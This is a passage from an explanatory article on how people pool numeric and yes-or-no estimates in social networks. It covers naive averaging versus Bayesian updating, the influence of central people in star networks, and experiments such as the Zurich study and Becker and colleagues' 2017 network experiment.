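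In this framework, discussion can improve the group estimate only if people differ in reliability. Tian, Wang and Bullo (2022) proved this for groups of any size in *How Social Influence Affects the Wisdom of Crowds in Influence Networks*. They also showed that the best influence weights are proportional to accuracy, defined as 1 divided by the variance of a person's error.

Suppose four of five people are typically off by 20 and the fifth, an expert, by 10. Their simple mean has an error variance of (4 × 400 + 100)/25 = 68, so it is typically off by about 8.2. The best weights are 1/2 for the expert and 1/8 for each of the others, which reduce the typical error to 7.1. A star of five with the expert at the centre has exactly these influence weights. If one of the other four is at the centre instead, the typical error is about 11.

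The expert can also have too much influence. If the other four share the remaining weight equally, the group beats its simple mean only when the expert's weight is between 20% and 80%. In this example, the expert shouldn't decide alone, despite clearly being the best judge.

### When most people start with no opinion

Golub and Jackson assume that everyone begins with an estimate, but often only a few people have heard of an issue and the rest get their first opinion from someone else. *Naïve Learning with Uninformed Agents* (Banerjee, Breza and colleagues, 2021) adapts the averaging model to this case. People ignore neighbours who have no opinion. Once at least one neighbour of a person without an opinion has one, that person adopts the average of their neighbours' opinions, and from then on averages like everyone else.

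The first opinions thus spread outwards until they meet. Each informed person's territory is the set of people closer to them than to any other informed person. Banerjee and colleagues show that an informed person's influence is roughly their territory's share of all the ties in the network. A popular person may therefore have little influence if other informed people surround them.

This makes influence unequal even in a ring. Suppose only the people at positions 0, 10 and 50 in a ring of 100 know anything. The boundaries between their territories lie halfway between them, so they get about 30%, 25% and 45% of the influence. Their three estimates then count for about as much as 2.8 equally weighted ones, a small loss.

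The loss can be nearly total in other networks, including some in which nobody has more than three ties. Banerjee and colleagues describe a wheel with a branching tree at its centre, whose outermost branches form spokes that reach the rim. In one version, the rim has about 43 million people and neighbouring spokes are about 438 people apart, but an opinion can cross the whole tree in about 30 steps. If only a few people, chosen at random, start with an estimate, they will almost certainly all be on the rim, where most people are. The opinion of whoever is closest to a spoke is likely to enter the tree first and come out of all the other spokes before rival opinions have spread far. As such networks grow, one person's estimate gets practically all the influence. If everyone had started with an estimate, the same networks would have reached the truth, because nobody in them is popular.

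Real networks are probably much less extreme. Banerjee and colleagues proved that in networks where most ties are local, with a few random shortcuts, the error variance stays within a constant factor of the best possible. They also simulated the process on the social networks of 75 villages in Karnataka, India, which averaged about 216 households each. When they chose the informed households at random, the final opinion lost 22.4% of the available information on average. It lost 34.4% when they placed 20 informed households in just three neighbourhoods, so the 20 estimates were only as informative as about 13. Almost no uninformed households get their first opinion from an informed household in the middle of a cluster, because its neighbours already have opinions.

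In simulations with two informed households, unequal territories predicted which villages lost more information, but unequal numbers of ties did not. The simulations used the villages' real ties but simulated the conversations, so the results show what would happen if villagers followed the averaging rule.

### How close can a network get to an ideal pool?

When forty equally reliable people are connected in a star network, their squared error is on average about ten times what it would be if they ideally pooled everything they know. In a ring network, their error eventually matches that of the ideal pool.

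When new information keeps arriving, a network may be unable to catch up with a pool that sees all the data at once. Carpentiero, Scala and colleagues (2026), in *A Fundamental Limit in Decentralized Decision-Making*, studied networks whose members receive a new observation every round and must decide which of several hypotheses is true. Members can communicate only with their neighbours, so the latest observations from distant members are always still on their way. Even if everyone forwards everything they receive, labels it with its origin and combines it perfectly, each member stays some number of rounds behind the pool. In the paper's worked example, the delay when all members are equally well informed is the average number of extra steps that information needs to arrive. This is about 11 rounds in a ring of 25 members where messages travel in one direction. The delay grows in proportion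 to the size of such a ring, but only logarithmically with the size of a random network.

The delay matters for such decisions because the probability of choosing wrongly falls exponentially. If the pool's probability of error halves every 11 rounds, a member who is 11 rounds behind remains about twice as likely as the pool to be wrong, however many rounds follow.

The result doesn't apply to estimating a number when we measure accuracy by squared error, which is roughly inversely proportional to the number of observations. After 1,000 rounds, a member of the ring who is 11 rounds behind has a squared error only about 1% larger than the pool's, and the gap keeps shrinking. In Golub and Jackson's model, everyone starts with a single estimate and no new data arrive. If naive averagers in that model are less accurate than the pool in the long run, the cause is the weights they end up giving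 one another's initial estimates, not the time information takes to travel.

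## Do people revise their beliefs as the averaging model says?

A large star network wastes most of its members' information if they average naively, but not if they are rational. The harm a central person does therefore depends on which description is closer to how people behave.

Economists call rational updaters *Bayesian* because they follow Bayes' rule, the rule of probability for revising a belief in light of evidence. Unlike a naive averager, a Bayesian works out how much of a neighbour's estimate is new information and gives weight only to that part.

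Most experiments that compare the two use questions with two possible answers rather than numerical ones. Each person gets a private clue that is probably right, makes a guess, sees their neighbours' guesses and guesses again. With only two answers, naive averaging becomes majority rule, in which people adopt whichever guess was more common in the last round among their neighbours and themselves.

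### Where the two models part

Suppose a bag holds either mostly yellow or mostly blue balls, and five people, A to E, each draw one ball in secret and put it back. A is connected to everyone, and the only other connection is between B and C. B and C draw blue, and the others draw yellow.

| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rounds 1 and 2, both models | yellow | blue | blue | yellow | yellow |
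| Round 3 onwards, naive | yellow | blue | blue | yellow | yellow |
| Round 3 onwards, rational | yellow | yellow | yellow | yellow | yellow |

B and C each see two blue guesses and one yellow, counting their own, so if they are naive they never change their minds. If they are rational, they notice that A saw all five first guesses before guessing again. A stayed with yellow, so most of the five balls must have been yellow, and B and C switch. To reason like this, they have to know who sees whom and trust A to count properly.

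The naive pair get stuck only because a yes-or-no guess can't show small changes of opinion. If the five instead share numbers, starting at 1 for yellow and 0 for blue, and give their own number the same weight as each one they see, they all settle at 0.6, which favours yellow.

*Testing Models of Social Learning on Networks* (Chandrasekhar, Larreguy and Xandri, 2020) proves a general version of this contrast. It defines a *clan* as a group whose members each have at least as many ties inside it as outside. If the members of a clan are all naive, then once they agree on a guess they keep it for ever, even if it is wrong. So when people exchange guesses in a growing network with many small clans, a lasting share of them can be wrong. Naive averagers who exchange numbers, however, would reach the truth in the same network, provided nobody has more than some fixed number of ties.

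### Villagers and students

Chandrasekhar and colleagues ran the same game with 665 villagers in Karnataka, India, and 350 students at a selective university in Mexico City. Participants played in groups of seven, sitting apart, each with a map of the network. They drew from a bag with five balls of one colour and two of the other, so a draw had a five-in-seven chance of showing the majority colour. They then guessed for about six rounds on average and could see all their neighbours' past guesses.

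The researchers picked out situations in which the two models disagree. A group of rational people who knew one another to be rational would score 0% on every row:

| | Villagers | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Clan stays with a wrong guess that rational people would have dropped | 94.6% | 30.3% |
| Person fails to copy a neighbour who sees everything they see and more | 82.9% | 54.5% |
| Person could have worked out the majority of the draws, but changes their guess as a naive person would | 94.5% | 60.0% |
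| Person reacts to a neighbour who can have nothing new to tell them | 93.1% | 61.4% |

Chandrasekhar and colleagues estimated that 10% of the villagers and 50% of the students were Bayesian. The villagers' figure is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The students' figure has a standard error of 18 percentage points, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 14% to 86%. The gap between the samples is still a reason not to treat naivety as a fixed human trait.

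Neither type explains everything people did. Under both models, people should follow the majority they can see in the second round, yet about 13% of guesses in each sample went against it. Such mistakes also make the second row of the table harder to interpret, since it can be sensible not to copy a better-informed neighbour who may have made one.

Grimm and Mengel (2020), in *Experiments on Belief Formation in Networks*, varied how much people knew about the network. Their groups had seven members, arranged in a star, a circle or a kite, and exactly four of the seven clues were correct. Some participants knew only their own neighbours, some also knew how many ties people in the network had, and some saw the whole map. The extra information changed the share of correct guesses, although a naive person would have no use for it. The naive model still fitted more individual decisions than the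 Bayesian one, but each correctly predicted only about 25–30% of the opinions that groups agreed on.

Grimm and Mengel found that people do discount what they hear from neighbours who share information, but more crudely than a Bayesian would. They proposed a rule in which people rely more on their own clue when more of their neighbours are connected to one another. The rule fitted behaviour in two other networks better than either standard model.

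People may correct for repetition so crudely because the problem is hard. In *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, Enke and Zimmermann measured how far individuals allow for overlap between their sources, on a scale from 0 (fully) to 1 (not at all). The median was 0.68 when sources overlapped, and it barely changed (0.65) when participants could earn about twice as much. In a simpler version of the task, it fell to 0. Many people can evidently correct for repetition when it is easy to see, but it is rarely easy to see in a network of forty people.

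### People who act one after another

Shoppers and doctors often make a decision once, after seeing what some earlier people chose. *Network structure and naive sequential learning* (Dasaratha and He, 2020) models naive people who treat each earlier choice as if it rested on a private clue alone. Suppose everyone sees the choices of everyone before them, and opinions lie on a scale where independent pieces of evidence add up. The second person's opinion contains the first person's clue once. The third person adds up both earlier opinions and so counts that clue twice, the fourth counts it four times and the fifth eight times. Each count equals the number of paths by which the clue can reach that person.

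In this example, the first clue gets half the weight in every later opinion, the same share as the centre of a star network. A rational third person would ignore the first person's choice, because the second person has already taken it into account. In some other networks, a rational person would have to subtract an early opinion that reached them twice.

Averaging can't produce this runaway counting, because the weights a person gives always add up to 1. In the sequential model, the weights can add up to more than 1, and people who see more earlier choices double count more. Extra ties should therefore make later people less accurate, but they don't affect accuracy in a large group of naive averagers with equal influence.

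Dasaratha and He (2019), in *An Experiment on Network Density and Sequential Learning*, tested this prediction on 1,040 online workers. In each of 260 sequences, 40 people took turns to guess "left" or "right". Everyone had a private clue and saw each earlier guess with a probability of 25% in sparse networks and 75% in dense ones. The researchers had decided in advance to compare the last eight people in each sequence:

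| Accuracy of the last eight | Sparse | Dense |
|---|---|---|
| Using only their own clue | 69.2% | 69.2% |
| Observed | 77.9% | 73.3% |
| Naive prediction | about 88% | about 78% |
| Rational prediction | not calculated | at least 96.8% |

Seeing others raised accuracy by 8.7 percentage points in the sparse networks and 4.1 in the dense ones, so the gain was about twice as large where people saw less (*p* = 0.024). Rational people could not have produced this difference, because they would have been nearly perfect in the dense networks. Dense networks helped slightly in the middle of the sequence, but over all 40 positions the two kinds of network did about equally well.

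A follow-up experiment supports the explanation that people overlook shared sources. This time the first 32 people saw no one else's guesses, so their own guesses were independent and didn't repeat earlier ones. Seeing more of these guesses helped later participants, who were right 68.2% of the time when they saw about a quarter of them and 72.5% when they saw about three quarters.

Participants did worse than even the naive model predicts, mainly because they stuck to their own clues. They went against those clues only 37% as often as the model predicts. The model therefore predicted the direction of the effect better than its size. The first few people in these networks became influential only because they came first and many others saw them, not because the networks were designed to put them at the centre.

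### Gatekeepers

The star and similar networks offer a sharper test, because one person in them knows more than the others. In *Behavioral and Structural Barriers to Information Aggregation in Networks* (2026), Agranov, Gillen and Persitz report on groups of 18 that played a guessing game over seven networks, with clues that were right 70% of the time. In one network, nine people are all connected to one another, and one of them, the gatekeeper, is also the only contact for each of the remaining nine. After the first round, the gatekeeper has seen everybody's guess. If everyone is rational, the gatekeeper adopts the majority's guess in the second round, the others copy it in the third, and the whole group is right unless the clues are tied.

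Neither step worked reliably. People whose first guess agreed with most of the guesses they saw almost always kept it, but those in the minority switched to the majority's side only a little more than half the time. Gatekeepers in the minority switched 59% of the time, and central people in stars 48%. Most people who disagreed with the central person after the second round did not then copy that person's guess. In stars, 46% switched to it, and in the gatekeeper network, 43% of the outer people and 29% of the gatekeeper's close-knit colleagues did. Agranov and colleagues calculate that these rates are far lower than a sensible response to central people's mistakes would produce.

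As a result, the networks with one central person did about as well as fully connected groups when the clues were almost evenly split, but did not improve when more of the clues were right. Fully connected groups did best overall, though they too did worse than both models.

The researchers then kept the gatekeeper network the same but gave the gatekeeper no clue, and everyone knew this. The group did better with 17 clues than it had with 18, so the gatekeeper's own opinion had been a bigger problem than the gatekeeper's position. More than 70% of the errors that gatekeepers had made when they started in the minority disappeared, and people who disagreed with the gatekeeper copied more often.

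The naive model failed in these games as well. It predicts that people whose only ties are within a close-knit cluster will adopt its first-round majority opinion and keep it. People already in the majority behaved as predicted 96% of the time, but those who would have had to switch did so only 50% of the time. Allowing for extra weight on one's own opinion, random mistakes, or a mixture of naive and Bayesian people did not make the standard models fit.

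### Revising a number

A yes-or-no guess measures influence crudely, because someone who goes from 90% sure to 60% sure still gives the same answer. Becker and colleagues found that people gave their own opinion an average weight of 0.63 when they first revised a numeric estimate. With that weight, one round of averaging would not make a person switch sides on a yes-or-no question, even if every neighbour disagreed, but it would move a numeric estimate 37% of the way to the neighbours' average. Some of the stubbornness in the guessing games could therefore be ordinary averaging that doesn't show up in yes-or-no answers.

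Becker and colleagues' data show more directly how people revise numbers. The 1,040 people in their networks could revise each estimate twice:

| New estimate | First revision | Second revision |
|---|---|---|
| Between the old estimate and the neighbours' average, or equal to one of them | 83.5% | 80.8% |
| Further from the neighbours' average, on the same side as before | 7.5% | 10.4% |
| Past the neighbours' average | 9.0% | 8.8% |

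(The notes in Becker's appendix swap the labels of the last two rows, but the formula there implies this reading.)

The top row includes people who didn't move at all. They made up 19% of that row in the first round and 35% in the second. So in the first round about two-thirds of all revisions moved towards the neighbours' average without passing it, and in the second just over half did.

This is good evidence that people compromise between their own number and other people's, but weak evidence that they do so naively, because a rational person would usually land between the two numbers too, at least the first time. The models differ more in later rounds, when a rational person discounts repetition. Self-weights did rise between the two revisions, as rational discounting would imply, but they would also rise if people lost interest in changing their answers. A 2012 experiment by Corazzini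 and colleagues, which Chandrasekhar and colleagues summarise, provides better evidence of double counting in numeric tasks. Groups of four exchanged numbers to estimate the average of their initial clues, and their final answers were influenced by repetition, as persuasion bias implies.

If everyone in a star network is equally reluctant to listen, the central person's long-run share of influence stays the same, but a central person whom the others distrust loses influence.

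If people put more weight on their own estimates each round, they can also stop revising before the centre gains its full long-run influence. Becker simulated people who become less responsive with each round and found slightly smaller effects in the same direction. For real groups, the influence weights after one or two revisions are therefore a better guide than the long-run weights.

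## What happened when both kinds of network were tested on people?

In experiments on numerical estimates, participants usually revise their answers a few times, and researchers then compare the group's final estimate with its first. In the best-known experiment, communication did not make the groups' estimates more accurate, even though the groups were decentralised.

### Groups of twelve in Zurich

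In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (2011), Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues split 144 students into 12 groups of 12, seated them in separate cubicles and asked every group the same six questions about Switzerland, such as how many murders the authorities had registered in 2006. The students answered each question five times and earned money for every answer within 40% of the truth, with larger payments for closer answers. On two questions, they saw none of the others' answers between attempts. On another two, they saw the mean of their group's 12 answers, and on the remaining two they saw all 12 answers and a chart of how these had changed.

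All 12 members saw the same information, so these groups were decentralised. If communication harmed them, it would be hard to attribute the harm to a dominant member.

Estimates of such quantities are lopsided, because nobody can guess below zero but some people guess far too high. The true number of murders was 198, and the median first answer was 170, but the mean was 838. Over all six questions, the mean was closer to the truth than a student's first answer only 21% of the time. Lorenz and colleagues therefore measured group error with the *geometric mean*. They averaged the logarithms of the answers and converted the result back, which stops a few huge answers from dominating. The geometric mean for the murders was 174, and over all the questions it was closer to the truth than 77% of first answers.

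When students saw other people's answers, their own became much more alike, but the error of the geometric mean did not fall significantly. The truth also ended up further from the middle of the answers. In a group of 12, it would ideally lie between the sixth and seventh answers in order of size. To bracket the truth after students had communicated, an outsider had to include about one more person on each side of the middle than in groups that saw nothing. The students became more confident even though their groups had not become more accurate.

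Lorenz and colleagues note that the error of the group estimate nevertheless fell slightly, especially when students saw the mean. They explain that most answers were too low while the mean was far too high, so seeing the mean pulled people up towards the truth. But communication made the spread of the answers a less reliable guide to how wrong the group might be.

### Better individuals, same group

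Farrell (2011) reanalysed the Zurich data in *Social influence benefits the wisdom of individuals in the crowd* and pointed out that the individual students had become more accurate. Rauhut (2011) agreed in *Reply to Farrell*, because the diversity prediction theorem implies that individual error must fall when diversity falls and group error stays the same.

Rauhut still saw a danger, which he called "collective tunnel vision". A decision-maker who consults a confident team with slightly different opinions may conclude that the truth lies somewhere between them, when their opinions have all shifted to the same side of it. The disagreement is about who will use the estimates. A student who was paid for her own answers gained by listening to others, but a minister who treats the range of expert opinion as a margin of error would do better to consult experts who had never spoken to one another.

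Becker raised a different objection, that groups of 12 are too small to show whether communication improves the group estimate. He and his colleagues drew answers from the Zurich data and simulated the experiment many times. The simulated experiments detected a real improvement less than half the time with groups of 12 and more than 80% of the time with groups of 40.

These simulations assume that people average naively, so they can't show that the Zurich groups really improved. But they mean that the lack of a significant improvement is only weak evidence that communication didn't help.

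### Groups of forty, with and without a centre

Becker, Devon Brackbill and Damon Centola then ran an experiment comparing the two kinds of network, and published it in 2017. They recruited 1,360 people online, and each took part only once. Becker's dissertation gives a full account of the experiment.

In each of 13 trials, two groups of 40 people answered the same questions. In one group, each person had ties to four others, in a random arrangement that stayed the same in every trial. The other group formed a star around a person the researchers picked at random. Another eight groups of 40 served as controls, whose members could revise their answers but saw nobody else's.

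The controls matter because people may improve just by thinking again. Becker describes a 1973 experiment by Gustafson and colleagues in which groups estimated more accurately after discussion than isolated individuals did. The groups had answered several times and the individuals only once, so nobody could tell whether discussion or practice had helped.

Each question had three rounds, with a minute for each answer:

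1. Everyone looked at the same picture and gave an estimate on their own.
2. People in the networks saw the mean of their neighbours' first estimates and answered again.
3. They saw the mean of their neighbours' revised estimates and gave a final answer.

Six of the trials used questions about counts and amounts, such as the number of sweets in a jar, the calories in a meal or the total price of some goods. The other seven used questions about percentages, such as the share of a crowd wearing hats. Participants earned more money for more accurate answers.

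Becker and colleagues divided each error by the standard deviation of the first answers to that question, so that errors on questions about calories and hats could be compared. An error of 0.7 means that the group estimate missed the truth by 0.7 standard deviations. They used absolute rather than squared errors.

### Equal ties

In the groups with equal ties, the average error of the mean fell by about 10%, from 0.69 to 0.62, and the error of the median fell by 12%, from 0.76 to 0.67. The error of the mean, averaged over each trial's questions, fell in 12 of the 13 trials. The typical member's individual error fell more, by 23%.

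As in Zurich, people's estimates became much more alike. Their standard deviation fell by 43%, so diversity, which is its square, fell by roughly two-thirds. The group estimate still improved, so a group can lose diversity without losing accuracy.

The average error of the control groups' means barely fell, from 0.69 to 0.68, and their members' individual errors fell by only 3%. Simply reconsidering an answer therefore explains little of what happened in the networks.

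Naive averaging among people with equal influence would not have changed the mean. Becker and colleagues say the mean improved because more accurate people tended to revise less, which gave them extra influence. The improvement in the median is less surprising, because most first answers on the count questions were too low and the mean was higher than the median, so moving towards the mean usually took people closer to the truth.

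The mean improved in 12 of the 13 trials, but in three of those its error fell by 0.01 or less. All three used count questions, on which the average improvement was 0.03, compared with 0.10 on percentage questions.

The percentage trials also reused the same five pictures, which makes it possible to see how different groups did on one problem. (Some groups estimated a share, such as people with hats, and others estimated the remainder.) Seven groups with equal ties judged each picture:

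| What people estimated | Groups whose mean became more accurate |
|---|---|
| Share of people wearing hats | 7 of 7 |
| Share of dots of one colour | 7 of 7 |
| Share of a rectangle in one shade | 6 of 7 |
| Share of umbrellas that are solid black | 4 of 7 |
| Share of characters that are the number 10 | 1 of 7 |

Whether communication helped seems to have depended heavily on the question. The main statistical test treats the 13 trials as separate observations, although there were only eight sets of questions, so it gives good reason to expect the same result with new people but less reason with new questions. The apparent dependence on the question fits the argument of *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, a later paper on why experiments in this field disagree.

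Later experiments used other kinds of question. In a second experiment in the dissertation, people made financial forecasts before and after seeing their peers' forecasts. Individual error fell by 25% on average, with no loss of group accuracy.

Politics is a harder test, because people who share a party may share a bias and reinforce it in one another. In a 2019 paper (abstract reprinted in MindBlog, 2019), Becker, Porter and Centola reported two online experiments with factual questions that Democrats and Republicans tend to answer differently. Participants saw only estimates from their own party, but they became more accurate and the two parties became less polarised. This can happen because two sets of estimates that both move towards the truth will usually move towards each other.

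### Stars

Estimates converged about as much in the star groups, where their standard deviation fell by 42%, as in the groups with equal ties. On average, neither the mean nor the median estimate of the star groups became reliably more or less accurate.

This average combines large movements in both directions. Becker and colleagues divided the questions by where the central person's first estimate lay. Suppose the truth is 100 and the group's initial mean is 90. A central person who says 105 pulls the mean towards the truth, and so does one who says 120, even though 120 is further from the truth than 90 is. A central person who says 70 pulls the mean away from the truth.

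| Central person's first estimate | Questions | Error before | Error after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Towards the truth | 30 | 0.56 | 0.32 | −43% |
| Away from the truth | 27 | 0.84 | 1.01 | +19% |

The benefit was a fall in error of 0.24, and the harm was a rise of 0.17. The percentages make the benefit look more than twice as large as the harm, mostly because the errors started at different levels.

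The distance between the central person's first estimate and the group's initial mean correlated at 0.92 with how far the mean then moved. One randomly chosen person's starting point therefore accounts for about 85% of the variation in how the average of 40 people changed. This strongly supports the averaging model's main prediction about star networks.

The 43% and the 19% are largely what we would expect once we know that the mean moves towards the central person's estimate. The error will usually fall if the truth lies in that direction and rise if it doesn't. There were exceptions both ways. The error rose on seven of the 30 questions where the central person's estimate lay in the direction of the truth. This can happen when the central person has so much influence that the mean overshoots the truth. If the truth is 100, the group's mean is 90 and the central person says 160, an influence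 weight of 0.44 moves the mean to about 120, further from the truth than before.

No one can use the distinction in advance, because anyone who knew whether the truth was above or below the mean could correct the group's estimate directly.

The central people saw the average of the other 39 estimates, and their own average error fell from 0.98 to 0.78. But everyone else depended on the central person's answers. On two of the 59 questions that groups in star networks attempted, the central person failed to answer in one of the first two rounds, so the other 39 didn't see the information they were supposed to. Becker and colleagues dropped both questions from the analysis.

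### Did the stars do worse than the groups with equal ties?

In the 2017 paper by Becker and colleagues, the error in centralised networks rose on 29 of the 57 questions and fell on 28. Their abstract could easily be read to mean that these networks usually became less accurate, because they write that in them "group estimates become more likely to increase in error".

The statement is fairer as a comparison, because the error rose on only 19 of 59 questions in the groups with equal ties. But Becker and colleagues compared each network's group error only with its starting point. They found a reliable improvement in one network and no reliable change in the other. That doesn't establish a difference between the two, since an unreliable improvement may be nearly as large as a reliable one.

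Becker's appendix lists the result for every question, so we can make the comparison. (The counts and averages below follow from those lists. A minus sign means that the group mean became more accurate.)

| | Equal ties | Star | Controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions on which the error fell | 39 of 59 | 28 of 57 | 15 of 34 |
| Groups whose average error fell | 12 of 13 | 7 of 13 | 5 of 8 |
| Average change, all groups | −0.07 | −0.04 | 0.00 |
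| Average change, count questions | −0.03 | +0.05 | +0.01 |
| Average change, percentage questions | −0.10 | −0.11 | −0.06 |
| Average size of a change, up or down | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.10 |

The groups with equal ties improved by 0.03 more than the stars, with a standard error of about 0.05, so the difference could easily be due to chance. On percentage questions, the stars improved slightly more. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a star makes a group's mean less accurate, on average, than equal ties do.

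The comparison with the controls is a little better for equal ties. Networks with equal ties have an advantage of about 0.05 on each kind of question, somewhat less than the overall fall of 0.07. But only two control groups answered percentage questions, and both improved without seeing anyone else's estimates.

The networks differ much more clearly in how much the error changed in either direction. A typical change was more than twice as large in a star. The biggest improvement was 0.80 in the stars and 0.41 in the networks with equal ties, and the biggest deterioration was 0.57 and 0.17 respectively. Putting a random person at the centre makes the result riskier even when the average error stays the same.

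In theory, with typical self-weights, a star of 40 people is only about as accurate as five independent people after two revisions, if errors are independent and lean neither way. Under those conditions, the mean of 40 first answers would typically have missed by about 0.16 standard deviations. The groups in this experiment missed by about 0.7, so most of their error must have come from people being wrong in the same direction. The theory therefore doesn't imply that these stars should have become much less accurate.

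When a group shares a large error, a random pull from the central person barely changes its average distance from the truth. Suppose the group's mean is 0.7 too low, and the central person is equally likely to move it up or down by 0.3. The error becomes either 0.4 or 1.0, which still average 0.7. But the average squared error rises 18%, from 0.49 to 0.58.

Becker and colleagues measured error as plain distance from the truth, which leaves out part of the disadvantage of a star network. This measure is reasonable if an error of 10 is exactly twice as bad as an error of 5. But for an engineer estimating a load, one large error may be far worse than two errors half its size, and then the star's extra risk matters.

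### What else differed between the two networks

In the star network, each of the 39 people on the edge saw only the central person's estimate, while everyone in the decentralised network saw the average of four people's estimates. If errors are independent, the random error in one estimate is typically twice as large as in an average of four. The star therefore gave most people less accurate information, as well as concentrating influence in one person.

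Participants could not tell which kind of network they were in, because the screens looked the same in both and nobody learned who was connected to whom. Someone on the edge of a star network did not know that the number on the screen came from a single person. This kept the two conditions comparable, but in most offices people know when they are listening to one colleague, and they might give that colleague's estimate less weight.

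A third network, in which everyone saw exactly one other person and was seen by exactly one, could separate the two effects. People would have as little information as those on the edge of a star, but the ties would be equal. In simulations by Becker and colleagues, the number of ties per person made almost no difference as long as everyone had the same number. But the simulated people give one neighbour's estimate as much weight as an average of several, so we can't use the simulations to find out whether real people do.

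The experiment also covers only the two extremes of Freeman's centralisation score, 0 and 1. Most organisations lie between them, with several well-connected people. In the simulations, the best-connected person's influence grew continuously with centralisation, and a small amount of centralisation did not remove the benefit that groups got from their more accurate members. The experiment did not test these intermediate networks on people.

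The Zurich students and the online participants never met and exchanged only numbers. Becker cites a 1955 experiment by Deutsch and Gerard in which people conformed significantly less when they were anonymous than when they could see one another. A central person who is also the boss could therefore influence a group more than the random strangers at the centre of these star networks did.

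## Why can the average improve when everyone has equal ties?

When everyone in a group has the same number of ties and the same self-weight, naive averaging leaves the group mean unchanged. Yet in the 2017 experiment by Becker and his colleagues, the mean became more accurate in groups of 40 whose members all had four ties. The median also improved, which is easier to explain.

### The median moves towards the mean

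Suppose five people estimate 20, 40, 60, 80 and 300, and the truth is 120. The median is 60, but the one very high estimate lifts the mean to 100. If everyone moves halfway to the mean, the estimates become 60, 70, 80, 90 and 200. The mean is still 100, but the median has risen to 80. Its error has fallen from 60 to 40 without anyone needing to know how accurate they were.

This helps only if the truth lies on the same side of the median as the mean does. In the groups with equal ties, Becker found that this was the case for 21 of the 24 estimates of counts and amounts, but for only 18 of the 35 estimates of percentages. Even then, the median can move past the truth. For the murders question in the Zurich experiment, the median was 170, the truth 198 and the mean 838, so if the students had all converged on the mean, their median would have gone from 28 too low to 640 too high.

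None of this can explain why the mean itself moved. For that, some members must have had more influence than others.

### Accurate people revised less

When people exchange numeric estimates, those with equal ties can still differ in influence because some are more stubborn than others. Becker and his colleagues therefore compared the error in each person's first estimate with how far that person had moved it by the end. Over 4,340 estimates by 1,040 people, the correlation was 0.41, so larger errors tended to be followed by larger revisions. Because the calculation compares each person's answers with that person's own average, it shows that people moved less on the questions they had answered well, not that some people are generally both accurate and stubborn.

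Part of the correlation arises because accurate people tended to start closer to their neighbours' average and so had less far to move. Someone who always moves a third of the way towards it will move by 10 if it is 30 away and by 2 if it is 6 away. After allowing for this distance, the researchers still found a correlation of 0.25. It was 0.13 for the first revision alone and 0.37 for the second.

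This adjusted correlation, calculated separately for every group and question, had a positive average in all 13 groups with equal ties, ranging from 0.06 to 0.47. Across the 59 questions those groups answered, it had a correlation of −0.71 with the change in the error of the mean, so the groups improved more on questions where accurate people held more firmly to their estimates. In the star networks, the same correlation was only −0.16 and could easily be due to chance, because the central person's estimate mattered far more than anyone else's stubbornness.

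Much of the −0.71 is arithmetic. If people with low estimates revise more than people with high ones, the mean rises. When the truth is above the mean, people with low estimates are also less accurate, so the mean improves and accurate people appear to hold firm. When the truth is below the mean, both results reverse. The −0.71 confirms that stubborn people pulled the mean towards themselves, but not that they were stubborn because they knew they were right. The consistently positive averages are better evidence that stubbornness and accuracy went together.

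Becker and his colleagues estimated that someone whose first answer was exactly right had a self-weight of about 0.74, and that each standard deviation of error lowered this by 0.05. Someone two standard deviations from the truth would have a self-weight of 0.64. With equal ties, long-run influence is proportional to 1 ÷ (1 − self-weight), so the accurate person would have about 38% more influence than the inaccurate one.

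That difference is modest, but so was the improvement. If the first estimates follow a bell curve whose mean is 0.7 standard deviations too low, self-weights like these would move the mean about 0.04 standard deviations towards the truth in two revisions. This is a rough calculation from the estimated self-weights, not a published result. The groups with equal ties improved by about 0.07 more than the controls, so the link between accuracy and stubbornness could account for roughly half of the gain.

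The link between error and self-weight is well supported only for percentage questions. For counts and amounts, the researchers found no significant link until they measured error on a logarithmic scale.

### Do people know when they are right?

Becker and his colleagues suggest two reasons why accurate people might revise less. They may sense that their estimate is reliable and give it more weight. Or they may have concentrated on the picture, which would improve their estimate and leave them less attention for other people's. To support the first idea, Becker's team cites a 2012 study by Koriat in which people's stated confidence correlated with their accuracy.

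In *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence*, Madirolas and de Polavieja (2015) looked for the same pattern in the Zurich data. They worked out how far each student had moved towards the group's answers and picked out those who had resisted. In one method, they dropped the most easily influenced students one at a time until the rest gave a clearly different answer from the whole group. In the other, they looked for clusters of students with similar estimates and similar resistance. Neither method uses the true answer.

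| Question | Truth | All students | Resisters, first method | Resisters, second method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the Swiss–Italian border (km) | 734 | 302 | 689–780 | 422–512 |
| Registered rapes | 639 | 257 | 624 | not applicable |
| Registered assaults | 9,272 | 3,685 | about 6,000–7,600 | 3,881–7,699 |
| People per square kilometre | 184 | 115 | no distinct group | 171–177 |

The estimates are geometric means or cluster centres, and the ranges come from different versions of each method. The resisters were closer to the truth on all four questions, often by a wide margin. Neither method found a distinct group of resisters on the other two questions.

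Madirolas and de Polavieja suggest that some students estimated the border's length from the straight line between its ends, which is about 288 kilometres, while others pictured its winding course. Students who used the straight line would know their estimate was crude and readily change it, while those who pictured the winding border would have good reason to reject such low numbers.

But the resisters may not have known more than the others. In all four cases the whole group's answer was too low and the resisters' was higher. *Crowd control*, a study of how people estimate large quantities, found that people gave more weight to others' estimates when these were higher than their own. If the Zurich students did this too, those with high estimates would have resisted more whether or not they knew anything. They would also have been more accurate, because most people guessed too low.

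The 2017 experiment suggests that a tendency to follow higher numbers doesn't fully explain the improvement. All seven groups improved on both the picture of people with hats and the coloured dots, although some groups estimated a share and others estimated the remainder. If people misjudge a picture in the same way in both versions, following higher numbers should have helped in one and hurt in the other.

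The way people compromise can also move the mean. Madirolas and de Polavieja found that the Zurich students' revisions fitted a geometric average. Someone who first says 50, then sees 200 and gives both numbers equal weight, would move to 100. The usual model takes the ordinary average, which is 125. The geometric average of two different numbers is always lower than the ordinary one, so such compromises lower the mean even if everyone has the same ties and self-weight. On the count questions in the 2017 experiment, the mean was usually too low already. If people there compromised in the same way, the accurate people's influence had to overcome this downward drift as well as the initial underestimate.

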